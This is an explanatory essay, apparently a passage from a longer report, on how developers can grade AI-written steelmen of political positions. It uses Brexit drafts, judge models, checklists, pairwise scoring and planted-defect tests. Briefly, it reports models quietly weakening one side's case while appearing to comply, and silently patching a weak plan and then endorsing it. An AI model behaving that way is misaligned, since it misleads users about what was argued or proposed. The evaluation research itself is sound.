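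*habermas machine*, an explanatory post on LessWrong, describes how the researchers trained the predictor:

1. Participants ranked four candidate statements.
2. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so that a ranking of four statements gave six comparisons.
3. The predictor read the question, one person's opinion and one statement, and produced a single number, *s*.
4. Training adjusted the predictor so that the statement the person preferred tended to get the higher number.

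The numbers translate into probabilities through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

probability of preferring statement 1 to statement 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Suppose a similar predictor, trained on Leave voters, gives draft B a score of 1.2 and the slogans a score of 0.2 for one voter. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that this voter prefers draft B is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73 per cent. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so 1.2 is not a pass or a fail by itself. The developer can use the average score of genuine Leave arguments, scored the same way, as the pass mark.

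Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. That result reflects the whole system, including its drafting, so it doesn't measure the predictor's accuracy. The researchers also compared the predictor with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger model that they prompted but didn't train on the rankings. According to the LessWrong post, Gemini predicted people's rankings better than chance but significantly worse than the predictor did.

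This 2024 result is some evidence for training a predictor over prompting a model. But Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations behind current models, and the researchers gave it only the question and the person's initial opinion. Poole-Dayan's judge also had the person's earlier ratings. A current model given such ratings might do as well as a trained predictor, so the result may no longer hold.

A developer would need to train a new predictor for steelmen, because a statement that five people with different opinions can accept probably concedes more than most Leave voters would want in the case for leaving. But the experiment's two separate ratings are worth copying. Participants rated how strongly they endorsed a statement and how good its argument was regardless of their own opinion. A developer could train one predictor on each rating, although people who like a draft tend to rate it highly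 on everything.

A predictor trained on adherents' ratings will also learn their mistakes. If Leave voters mark drafts down for conceding that trade has become harder, an accurate predictor will do the same.

### Judges have leanings of their own

A judge may also favour one side because of its training. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models by having them place about 1,000 news articles on a seven-point scale from far left to far right, using only the headlines and opening paragraphs. The models correctly labelled 19.2 per cent of far-left articles but only about 2 per cent of far-right ones, which they often labelled as moderate. They also tended to place neutral articles left of centre.

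A judge with this weakness might not notice that a right-wing draft is more extreme than most of its own side would accept, but the study doesn't establish that. Its "correct" labels came from organizations that rate whole news outlets, so an ordinary report about a flood would be labeled far right if a far-right outlet published it. Placing an article on a political scale is also a different task from judging an argument.

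A model that answers a political questionnaire like a centrist may still be a biased judge, so a developer has to test its judging directly. Sakhawat and colleagues compared the economic views models expressed on such questionnaires with the models' errors on economic news and found almost no relationship (r = 0.065).

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 questions without agreed answers, many of them moral dilemmas. Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective, judged the debates. Each question came up repeatedly with different debaters, and the judge picked the same position in about 85 per cent of its verdicts on a given question. When a single model argued and the judge asked it questions, the figure was 78 per cent.

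The researchers suspect that the judge already had opinions and largely stuck to them. But one position in a dilemma may also be easier to defend, and a good judge would then pick it repeatedly too. Human verdicts on the same debates would help distinguish these explanations, but the study had no human judges. When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured whichever one spoke last. A developer who uses paired comparisons should therefore show the judge each pair in both orders.

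Carro and her colleagues also estimated each debater's beliefs by asking it every question several times in different wordings. Debaters won more often when they argued for the position they had consistently chosen. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own position as clearer and more relevant. A Leave-leaning model's case for Remain might therefore get a high mark for quality and still lose a debate. The two results may not conflict, because they came from different judges answering different questions. The researchers call their method of measuring beliefs relatively weak.

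### Testing the judge on adherents it hasn't seen

A developer can detect all these problems by comparing the judge's ratings with a held-out set of adherents' ratings that were not used to build the judge. The held-out ratings should come from new people and, where possible, new topics, because a judge that accurately predicts what Leave voters like may be inaccurate for supporters of gun control.

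The results need reporting separately for each side. Suppose adherents rate 100 Leave drafts and 100 Remain drafts, each for their own side, and accept 60 of each. The judge then scores the same drafts. These figures are invented:

| | Leave drafts | Remain drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by adherents, and the judge agrees | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Rejected by adherents, but the judge accepts | 20 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
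| Overall agreement | 74% | 90% |

The judge accepts half of the Leave drafts that Leave voters reject, but only a tenth of the Remain drafts that Remain voters reject. A model could therefore write much worse cases for Leave than for Remain without the difference showing in this judge's verdicts. A developer who looked only at combined agreement could miss this problem, because that figure is 82 per cent, close to the one for Anthropic's human graders.

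Adherents disagree with each other, so even a perfect judge wouldn't match every rating. To find a realistic target, the developer can split the Leave voters into two random groups and see how well one group's average ratings predict the other's. If the judge predicts a group's averages about as well as the other group does, it has little room to improve.

This costs far less than having people grade everything. Forty ratings per draft are enough to detect a gap of about a full point, so 100 drafts need 4,000 ratings. If each session covers ten drafts and costs £1.75, that comes to £700 for each side, before panel fees. The developer has to repeat the test after changing the judge, its instructions or the kind of answer it grades. Planted-defect tests, in which someone deliberately weakens a sound argument, can add drafts with known faults.

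*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends validating automated judges against people, particularly for perspectives the judge doesn't know well. These perspectives often have the fewest adherents to recruit. If a developer can't find enough adherents to test the judge, the developer should report the score as the judge model's own rating and make no claim about what adherents would accept.

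## Reference arguments and checklists written in advance

A developer who can't show every new draft to Leave voters can consult them once and store the result, either as a checklist of points the case must contain or as a complete argument they have approved. A judge model then compares each draft with this material, so it has to guess less about what Leave voters think.

### Scoring a case against a checklist

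The judge marks each checklist point as present or absent. A program then calculates the usual weighted average for a rubric, which here is the weight of the points present divided by the total weight. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, uses the same average as a reward but has the judge mark each criterion from 0 to 4.

The table applies a checklist to Leave drafts B and C, using two sets of invented weights. One set reflects how often Leave voters might mention a point, and the other reflects how much a political theorist might think it adds to the argument.

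| Point | Voters' weight | Theorist's weight | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British voters should control the laws they live under | 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Free movement prevented limits on EU immigration | 4 | 1 | Yes | No |
| The UK paid in more than it got back | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Leaving is worth its economic cost | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| EU laws are hard for voters to reverse | 1 | 4 | No | Yes |
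| A stronger European Parliament wouldn't solve this | 1 | 4 | No | Yes |

With the voters' weights, B scores 13/15, or 0.87, and C scores 9/15, or 0.60. C has the stronger argument but loses because it leaves out immigration and the budget. The theorist's weights reverse the result, giving B 0.47 and C 0.87. So whoever sets the weights decides whether the typical case or the strongest one scores higher. A developer could partly avoid this problem by writing a separate checklist for each line of argument and using each draft's best score, so that a case about self-government doesn't lose marks for ignoring immigration.

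A draft can also collect points just by mentioning everything. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote checklists for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so *MoReBench* also reports a length-adjusted score, which multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of its answers in characters. A model that averages 0.9 with 2,000-character answers drops to 0.45, below one that averages 0.6 with 1,000-character answers. The criteria have weights from −3 to +3, and a Leave checklist could also use negative weights, for example to penalize a case that attributes the vote to dislike of foreigners.

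### Comparing a draft with an approved argument

A checklist can't measure how well the points fit together. The slogans would get 5 marks out of 15 for "take back control", the same as a careful argument would get for that point. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads the draft and an argument that Leave voters have approved, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one.

One verdict is weak evidence, so developers combine many of them using the Bradley–Terry model, as the Habermas Machine's predictor did. The formula is simpler with a strength, γ, for each argument in place of eˢ:

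probability that argument *i* beats argument *j* = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Suppose draft C has a strength of 3 and the approved argument a strength of 2. C should then win 3 / (3 + 2), or 60 per cent, of their comparisons. Draft B, with a strength of 1, should win a third of its comparisons with the approved argument. The program estimates the strengths that best fit the recorded wins and losses, so it can rank B and C even if no judge has compared them directly. A draft that wins at least half of its comparisons with the approved argument is at least as strong, so the approved argument also serves as a pass mark.

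Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested how well language models make these comparisons. They used an existing collection of 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics, from which crowdworkers had compared 13,952 pairs. The crowdworkers judged which argument was better logically (whether the premises support the conclusion), rhetorically (whether it would persuade its audience) and dialectically (whether it helps to resolve the disagreement, partly by answering objections). Twelve open-weight models judged the same pairs three times each, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then ranked the arguments with the Bradley–Terry model and compared the language models' rankings with the human one.

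The best model, Llama-70B, agreed with the crowdworkers on 53 per cent of pairs when it had three worked examples for each topic. Always choosing the first argument would have agreed on about 47 per cent. The model's ranking was more useful. Its rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.48, compared with 0.12 for always choosing the first argument. Two of the other models chose the second argument too often, and their rankings were almost unrelated to the human one.

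The published kappa for Llama-70B is 0.493, which the researchers call moderate. But it isn't comparable with the kappas for Anthropic's judges, because random guessing scored 0.286 on the same measure and should score close to zero on Cohen's kappa.

Only one crowdworker compared each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed, and a model can hardly be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Most of the arguments were only a few sentences long, and newer models have since come out. The bigger problem for grading steelmen is that Ocampo and colleagues measured agreement with crowdworkers in general. Leave voters might rank Leave arguments differently, and a developer would need comparisons from Leave voters to find out.

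### Where the references come from

Surveys of adherents are a natural source for a checklist, because a grader can weight each reason by the share of adherents who give it. In the British experiment on Brexit, vaccines and veganism, Leave voters already gave 300 reasons for their own side. Campaign leaflets are easy to find and contain points that many adherents will recognize, but campaigns write them to win votes. Someone would have to check claims such as the one that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week before putting them on a list.

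Scholars who hold the position can supply stronger arguments. A smaller set of 150 examples in *MoReBench* probably comes closest to a checklist written by a position's own adherents. For each example, an expert listed what good reasoning would contain according to a single moral theory, such as Kant's. But the experts worked from a definition of the theory and didn't have to believe it.

Debate archives contain complete arguments, mostly by people who believe them. In the *New York Times* series Room for Debate, invited writers answered the same question in short essays, and *Boston Review* forums collect longer replies to a lead essay. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,039 essays from 195 of the newspaper's debates and 448 from 61 of the forums. In the newspaper's debates, 65 per cent of the writers' main arguments had no close match among the other essays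 on the same question. A single approved argument per side would therefore leave out much of what that side's supporters say.

Software can help organize an archive. *A Community-Based Approach for Stance Distribution and Argument Organization* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026) describes a system that extracts the main arguments from a collection of articles and groups those that share a topic, keywords, names or meaning. In its example on gun control, one group is about the Second Amendment and another is about the effect of gun laws in different countries. A developer could take one reference argument from each group. But the system assumes that every argument in an article supports the article's side, so if a Leave article quotes a Remain argument to rebut it, that argument could end up on the Leave list.

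Someone still has to choose among the candidate essays. An employee who voted Remain might sincerely pick the Leave essay that seems most reasonable to them, which could be the one that concedes the most to Remain. It would be better to have Leave voters and pro-Leave experts choose from a shortlist.

Chiu and her colleagues had a second expert review every checklist. To test whether the checklists favoured particular conclusions, they had experts write good reasoning for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two groups of answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be chance. Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias, but the test is worth copying. A developer could ask Leave supporters for equally good cases, some based on sovereignty and others on immigration, and change the checklist's weights if one type scores much lower.

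### Old references and new arguments

Saha and colleagues note that the reasons people give on a question depend on current events, which makes fixed categories of argument impractical. For example, a checklist for the Leave side of Brexit written in June 2016 would include control of immigration. It wouldn't include a response to the record net migration of 2023, after Britain had gained that control, though a reader today would expect one. Each reference therefore needs a date, and the developer needs to review it after major events. References may not be worth writing for questions on which the arguments change every few months. Kim and her colleagues left out such debates, using two models to flag those where the natural answer would change within about a year.

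New arguments are harder to grade with a checklist, which gives no credit for a point that isn't on it. If Leave C were the first text to argue that a stronger European Parliament wouldn't help, a list compiled from earlier writing would omit that step. A pairwise comparison can reward a new argument, since a draft can beat the approved argument without resembling it. Judges may still prefer familiar arguments, though. Kim and colleagues report that human-preference evaluators favoured common ones.

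The developer can catch good new arguments by looking for drafts that do badly on the checklist but beat the approved argument. The developer can then show these drafts to Leave voters and add the new points if the voters accept them.

### Should people or models write the checklists?

Developers would like models to write the checklists as well, since experts are slow and expensive. *RubricHub* (2026) describes three methods already in use: a model writes the criteria itself, extracts them from documents people wrote, or infers them from people's choices between answers. The evidence on the quality of these checklists seems contradictory.

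In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had judge models pick the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs, many selected because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The judges used either a checklist they wrote themselves or one written by human experts who hadn't seen the answers. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human preference 58 per cent of the time with its own checklist and 85 per cent with the human one. The gap was between 22 and 28 points for all seven models tested. Having a model write more checklists for the same task didn't help.

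Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are much more optimistic. They asked models to write checklists for 100 MoReBench dilemmas and found that three leading models included 84 to 89 per cent of the content of the philosophers' lists. On a set of 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, points listed only by a model outnumbered points listed only by a philosopher by 2.26 to 1.

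Models did most of the checking, however. GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique to one side, and its own checklists got the best ratio of the 11 models, at 4.44 to 1. The small LLaMA 3.1 8B also captured more of the philosophers' content than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, which suggests that the points were easy to think of or the judge was lenient. Many of the models' extra points were about balanced framing or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. It would be wrong to require balanced framing in a one-sided case for leaving.

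The two studies also used different tasks. Zhang and colleagues used short lists of essential requirements for coding, science, safety and general chat, while the philosophers' lists had at least 20 points per dilemma. Kim and her colleagues' results are closer to the Brexit question and may explain part of the conflict. When they told five models to vary their arguments as much as possible, a typical model found only about half of the human writers' distinct main arguments. Together the five found 98 per cent of the arguments that several people had made but only 68 per cent of those that one person had made. Models would probably list the points in draft B without much help, but are more likely to miss those in draft C.

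Results in other subjects are mixed. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) reports that replacing human checklists with model-written ones does not consistently preserve accuracy when grading short answers. *RubricRAG* (2026) found only moderate similarity between model-written and human lists for health and research questions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that checklists were more accurate when the model writing them had a reference answer, and that a generic list applied to every prompt worked less well as a training reward than lists written for each prompt. For Brexit, this suggests giving the model several approved Leave essays, since a list based on a single essay would repeat that essay's omissions.

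People also make mistakes when they write criteria. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, without depending on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria as breaking this rule and rewrote them, which raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar see this as evidence that the original scores understated the tested models' abilities.

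But the rewritten lists were also worse at separating good answers from adequate ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. A developer who applied the same rule to the Leave checklist would probably remove the last two points in the table, because they belong to one line of argument. The list would then be fairer to different Leave cases but would no longer reward what makes draft C strong.

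### Letting adherents correct the references

The best reason to use stored references is that people can read them before any steelman is graded. A Leave voter who notices that the checklist omits fishing rights can say so, and the developer can add the point. Such an omission is much harder to find inside a judge model.

References are also cheap to reuse. At £1.75 per session, 40 Leave voters could review a checklist for £70 before panel fees, which is less than it costs to get a precise rating of one draft from adherents. The developer can then apply the checklist to thousands of answers. Marking them can be cheap too. When Chiu and her colleagues compared possible judges, GPT-oss-120b was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 and cost $1.91, compared with $156.12 for GPT-5.

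Judges can mark badly even with a good checklist. With checklists written by humans, the judges in RubricBench still disagreed with the human preference at least 15 per cent of the time. In one case, a judge noticed that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because it was better explained. If the judge only marks points as present or absent and a program calculates the score, the judge can't make that mistake. But the judge can still tick a point that the draft states badly, and Leave voters who approved the checklist may still reject the draft.

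## How graders detect a weakened version of a view

A draft can include every point on a checklist and still make its side look bad. It might put the points in opponents' words, follow each one with a rebuttal, or leave out the step that connects them. Readers who see only the draft can easily miss this. *Fooling the Victim* (Stevens, 2021) explains that nothing in a straw man has to be fallacious in itself, and that the problem becomes apparent only when someone compares it with a more accurate account of the view.

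A grader can compare a draft with the source it is meant to report, with the other side's case in the same answer, or with a version that an adherent wrote. Each comparison reveals different distortions.

### Ten ways to weaken a case

A straw man distorts a person's commitments, Walton's term in *The straw man fallacy* for the claims they have taken on and can be expected to defend. In *Interpreting Straw Man Argumentation*, Macagno and Walton (2017) describe three ways to do this: misquoting people, misreporting what they said, and taking their words out of context.

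A critic can distort a view without changing an opponent's words. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, describe the weak man, where a critic picks out the worst of the other side's real arguments, and the hollow man, where the critic invents a silly argument and attributes it to a vaguely described opponent. They think these moves are sometimes harmless, as when a speaker clears away a bad argument before discussing better ones, but fallacious when used to end the discussion or make opponents look incompetent. In the Brexit prompt, the user asked for the strongest case, so a weak man fails even if the model uses it harmlessly.

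The table adds six forms that need no opponent and no refutation. A model can produce them while apparently doing what the user asked.

| Form | Example | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man | "Leave voters wanted Britain to stop trading with Europe." | The source |
| Quotation out of context | "Even Leave supporters admit that 'trade with Europe may be harder now'." | The source |
| Hollow man | "Some Remain voters want to abolish Parliament." | The source, if anyone can find one |
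| Weak man | "Britain was right to leave because the EU needs us more than we need it." | An adherent's version |
| Opponents' vocabulary | "Staying would have left trade policy with the Brussels bureaucrats, who are good at it." | An adherent's version |
| Motives instead of reasons | "Remain voters wanted to keep their cheap builders." | An adherent's version |
| Missing premise | "Britain should have stayed because its exporters have to follow EU rules anyway." | An adherent's version |
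| Distancing | "Some believe that leaving gave voters control over immigration." | The other side's case |
| Rebuttal inside the case | "Britain can now sign its own trade deals, though these have added little to the economy." | The other side's case |
| Thinner evidence | "Membership was good for trade in various ways." | The other side's case |

The missing premise, from Remain C, is that membership gave British voters a share in writing the rules their exporters follow. Without it, the sentence in the table gives no reason to stay. A reader who didn't know the full argument might conclude that Remain's case was poor.

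"Some believe" can introduce a real reason or an invented one. Aikin and Casey treat phrases like "some say" as the usual sign of a hollow man, because they hide the fact that nobody in particular holds the view. But Leave voters do believe that leaving gave them control over immigration, so in that example the phrase only makes the claim sound doubtful. That is unfair if the Remain half of the answer states flatly that membership "gave" people rights and "increased" trade. The style is irritating but fair if both halves use "some believe" throughout.

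To decide whether a reason is invented, a developer could borrow a rule from *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which covers straw men in research papers. Annotators marked a rejected alternative as a straw man if no competent author in the field would seriously adopt or defend it. They could also answer "unsure", and were told to ignore whether the phrase annoyed them. For Brexit, the developer would ask whether any informed Remain supporter would defend abolishing Parliament.

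Graders can easily confuse a rebuttal inside the case with an honest concession. In Leave B, the supporter admits that trade may be harder and then explains why leaving was worth it, whereas in the table's example the opponent's point comes last. Thinner evidence on one side is only a reason for suspicion, as with Anthropic's paired prompts, so a grader then has to check whether adherents cite better evidence.

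### What a judge model has to see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much judges depend on having something to compare a text with. In one of their examples, an assistant said the passages it had retrieved didn't show the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this cautious answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

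The researchers tested three judge models whose prices differed at least tenfold. On one benchmark of factual claims, they measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it. Only 32 of the 81 numerical predictions the researchers tested met their target, which makes the measurements more useful than the theory behind them.

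A reference argument can also mislead a judge. On news summaries, seeing the original article raised the judge's precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real fault, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82 per cent of that gain. A case for leaving the EU, like a summary, can be written well in many ways, so a judge with a single approved essay might treat every difference from it as a defect. That is another reason to use several essays. The judge should also identify the passage behind each complaint. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required citations, false alarms fell by about a seventh.

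All of this concerns factual errors, which can be checked against a known source. No comparable document lists what Leave voters think, so a judge of steelmen will probably gain less.

### Why a weak man passes a check for accuracy

The claim that the EU sold more to Britain than Britain sold to it is largely accurate, and Leave campaigners did use it to argue that the EU needed Britain more. The weak man in the table is therefore a fair report of a real argument, and Aikin and Casey note that such reports can be "scrupulously accurate". It is still misleading because it implies that Leave has no better argument.

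In one example, a supporter of local food gives several reasons for it, including less use of petroleum-based fertilizer, less transport and stronger farm economies. A critic disputes only the fuel savings from reduced transport, then dismisses the whole movement. The critic may well be right about fuel but has not answered the other reasons.

One useful instruction for catching a weak man is to name the best argument for the position that the draft leaves out, then compare it with the ones it includes. On Brexit, for example, comparing the Leave case with the Remain case helps only if the Remain case includes Remain's better arguments.

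Adherents, too, can miss a weakened version of their own view. Stevens disagrees with the many writers on the straw man who assume it can fool only onlookers, since people know what they themselves meant. She imagines Susan, who leaves her job in the early 1970s because of what we would now call sexual harassment. Susan has no term for it and gives her father a confused account. He replies that every job has annoying people, and she accepts his description and asks for her job back.

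As Mill observed, people can also forget the grounds for a belief. A Leave voter who thought hard about sovereignty in 2016 may remember only the conclusion, and so accept a draft that skips the main step of the argument. Stevens warns that the distorted version may then replace the person's own account in their memory. Her cases are imagined, so we can't use them to estimate how common this is. But they are a reason to let adherents read a fuller argument alongside the draft before asking whether anything is missing.

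### Testing a grader with planted defects

Developers can find out what a grader misses by weakening good arguments themselves. A planted-defect test works like this:

1. Collect arguments that adherents have approved, say 100 for Leave and 100 for Remain.
2. Copy each argument and introduce one defect from the table.
3. Keep the length and style the same. If removing a premise makes the copy shorter, add a harmless sentence.
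4. Have someone else confirm that the copy contains the intended defect and no others.
5. Show the grader both versions and ask which makes the better case. Then repeat the question with the order reversed.
6. Count the defect as detected only if the grader picks the intact version both times.

The last rule catches graders that favour a version because of where it appears. A grader that always picks the version it reads first would detect none of the weakened versions, and one that guesses independently each time would detect about a quarter. The developer should also include some copies that someone has reworded without weakening them. If the grader consistently prefers the originals to these copies too, it is reacting to the rewording.

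Suppose the grader detects 92 of the 100 defects in Remain arguments and 78 of the 100 in Leave arguments. The gap is 14 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 100) ≈ 0.0495

The 95 per cent interval is 1.96 standard errors, or about 9.7 points, either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly 4 to 24 points. This is good evidence that a gap exists, but its size remains uncertain. With 400 arguments per side, the interval would be half as wide. This grader misses 22 weakened Leave cases for every 8 weakened Remain cases.

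That might not be the grader's fault, because the developer may have planted milder defects in the Leave arguments. To check, the developer can have Leave and Remain voters take the same test for their own sides. If each group detects about 95 of 100, the defects are probably about equally hard to detect and the grader is at fault. The developer also needs separate results for each type of defect, and 100 arguments spread across ten types provide only ten of each, which is far too few.

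A grader can do well on pairs and still miss the weakening in practice, because a rubric normally has it score one answer at a time. It might prefer the intact version when it sees both, yet give each an 8 out of 10 when it sees them separately. The developer should therefore also have the grader score each version separately and count how often the weakened one scores lower.

### What published tests have found

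Nobody seems to have published a planted-defect test for steelmen of political views, but researchers have tested judge models this way on other tasks. *MAWILE* (2026) cites an earlier example, a 2024 benchmark called FBI, which lowers the quality of answers in known ways and checks whether judges detect the drop.

The most relevant results come from engineering. *EngTrace* (2025) describes a test in which researchers inserted one defect into each of 120 correct solutions. They changed a digit in 60 solutions and misstated a rule or formula in the other 60, leaving the numbers unchanged. Judge models saw the faulty step and the original step separately, and had to flag only the faulty one. The four judges labelled at most about a third of the misstated rules and formulas as errors, or up to 33 of the 60 if the vague label "other" also counts.

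A missing premise in Leave C is more like a misstated rule than a wrong digit, so judges may well overlook it. Engineering rules at least have correct versions that a judge can learn. On the other hand, these judges didn't see the two steps side by side, and seeing them that way would have made the task easier.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), which tests judges of images and text, reports how often a judge gives a damaged answer the same score as the original and how often it fails to choose the better of two answers. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) requires every planted change to keep the grammar intact, to matter to the answer, and to leave no trace of the original information elsewhere. The last requirement is important when the change removes a premise, because a grader is right not to report the premise as missing if another sentence in the draft still implies it.

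Planted defects should also vary in how hard they are to detect. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) summarizes experiments suggesting that straw men work better when they stay close to the original wording, leave out connecting words such as "because", and target one specific argument instead of the whole position. A developer who plants only crude insults will overestimate how well the grader detects defects.

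Human graders should say what is wrong with a weakened version as well as which version they prefer. In *Fallacies and biases* (2024), Seremeta, Flecken and Andone asked people to rate arguments in political exchanges where the second speaker replied with a straw man, and later interviewed them about the arguments. The researchers concluded that evaluating an argument is different from identifying the fallacy in it. A Leave voter might mark down a weakened case for Leave because it feels hostile, without noticing which reason was left out.

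### Asking the model to apply the view

A model may know a view only as a set of familiar phrases. A developer can check for this by asking the model how a supporter would answer the best objection, and which claim, if false, would most damage the case. The developer can also describe a new situation and ask what supporters would say about it.

In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały tried this with the views of two political philosophers. John Rawls accepted inequalities only if everyone had fair opportunities and the worst-off benefited most. Robert Nozick thought any distribution was just if people had acquired and exchanged their property without violating anyone's rights. The researchers asked seven models to imagine a world of intelligent geometric shapes and say what would make it just, according to Rawls or to Nozick. In this world, shapes with fewer angles find it easier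 to join the Highest Council, and no shape chooses its angles.

The researchers marked the answers much as they would mark student essays. All seven models recalled Rawls's theory, but only four fully recalled Nozick's. Five applied Rawls's theory correctly, and four applied Nozick's correctly. Qwen2.5-7B attributed Rawls's "difference principle" to Nozick and mixed the two theories. The larger Llama model recalled Nozick well enough but gave a generic answer about non-discrimination, an idea he didn't use. A rubric that checked only for the right terms would have missed that failure. Gemma-2-27B gave a patchy account of Nozick's theory but applied it correctly.

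These models date from late 2024, and current ones would probably do much better. The marking was also somewhat uneven. Two small models misread the scenario in the same way when answering for Rawls, but one got full credit for application and the other only partial credit. The researchers also graded against their own understanding of the theories, and no Rawlsians or libertarians checked it.

A good new case for Brexit is one where the straw man and the real view lead to different answers. Suppose Britain could join a union with Canada, Australia and New Zealand in which the other governments could outvote Britain and only an unelected commission could propose repealing a law. According to Leave A, Leave voters miss the empire, so they should welcome the union. According to Leave C, they should object for the same reason they objected to the EU. The developer would need to put the question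 to some Leave voters first, and drop it if they disagreed too much.

An application test measures the model's knowledge of the view, so graders still need to read the draft. If a model answers the question about the new union well but writes something like Leave A when asked for the case for leaving, the problem is its writing rather than its knowledge of the argument.

### Measuring caricature automatically

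Researchers who use models to simulate people have tried to measure distortion without human readers. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, defined a caricature as text that makes a persona easy to identify (individuation) by exaggerating its typical features. To test a simulated Leave voter's comments on health, their method would go as follows:

1. Have the model write comments on health as a Leave voter, comments on health as an unspecified "person", and comments as a Leave voter on no particular topic.
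2. Train a classifier to tell the Leave voter's health comments from the person's. If it can't, there is no caricature.
3. Find the words that distinguish the Leave voter without a topic from the person discussing health, and use them to build a scale between the two.
4. Measure where the Leave voter's health comments fall on that scale.

The exaggeration score is:

exaggeration = (*t* − *n*) / (*p* − *n*)

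Here *t* is the average position of the comments under test, *n* is the average for the unspecified person, and *p* is the average for the persona without a topic. If *n* is −0.2, *p* is 0.6 and *t* is 0.4, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The simulated voter's comments are then three quarters of the way from those of an unspecified person discussing health to those of a Leave voter given no topic.

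Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 15 personas. Conservatives were among the five most exaggerated in both an online forum and an interview setting, and broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. But the method missed some obvious stereotypes. Simulated women got low scores even though one wrote happily about her new vacuum cleaner. The method would also work poorly on Brexit, since Leave voters largely use the same words as anyone else discussing leaving the EU. *Shachi* (2025) later used the same test as a benchmark task for a simulation framework.

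The 2023 method compares a model's output only with other output from the same model. Later studies compared simulations with real people. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues had models reply to political posts as 1,186 real X users. When DeepSeek was told only that a user leaned Republican, about 45 per cent of its replies leaned Republican. Adding the user's past posts raised this to 95 per cent. But for politically neutral users, the extra context cut the share of neutral replies from 71 to 13 per cent. Across the models, more context made replies more consistent with the user's politics but also more extreme and toxic. The increase in extremity and toxicity was greater for right-leaning users than for left-leaning ones.

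Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built simulated Americans from survey answers and compared them with the survey's respondents, who had rated how warmly they felt towards each party from 0 to 100. The simulated partisans exaggerated the gap in warmth between their own party and the other by 15 points. Removing statements such as "You hate Donald Trump" from their descriptions brought the gap into line with the survey. The simulated Democrats and Republicans still called each other hypocritical, selfish and mean until the researchers also removed the party labels. No version of the descriptions matched all the real-world figures.

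So a developer who tells a model to "be a passionate Leave voter" before asking for a steelman may get a caricature, and should ask directly for the argument instead. But a low exaggeration score is weak evidence that the argument is complete. These measures, like the regression that separated genuine party statements from fakes, work on the wording, so a calm, moderate text can score low and still lack its main premise.

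### Improving a view until its holders don't recognize it

Aikin and Casey call the opposite error, replacing a claim with a stronger one, an iron man. In a 2012 television interview, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended him by arguing that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's presidency, which is a much better claim but not the one Cantor made. This defense also made the interviewer look uninformed, although she had her facts right.

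The same thing can happen within a two-sided answer. Suppose the Leave half argues that Britain should have left the EU's political institutions but stayed in the single market and kept free movement. This avoids most of the economic objections, but it gives up control over immigration and leaves Britain following rules it no longer has a vote on, so many Leave voters would say it isn't their position. Remain's argument about customs checks then seems irrelevant, because the model has removed the claim that argument was meant to rebut.

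*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) warns of a similar problem. When users ask a model to steelman a weak plan, the model may fix the plan's gaps without saying so and then approve a plan that nobody proposed.

A grader should allow a steelman to strengthen the argument, because that is its purpose. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter rule, instructing its judge to count "artificially strengthening" a weak argument as misrepresentation. That rule makes sense when the task is to report what someone wrote, gaps included, but it is too strict for a steelman. Under it, Leave C would fail for adding a theory that few Leave voters have thought about.

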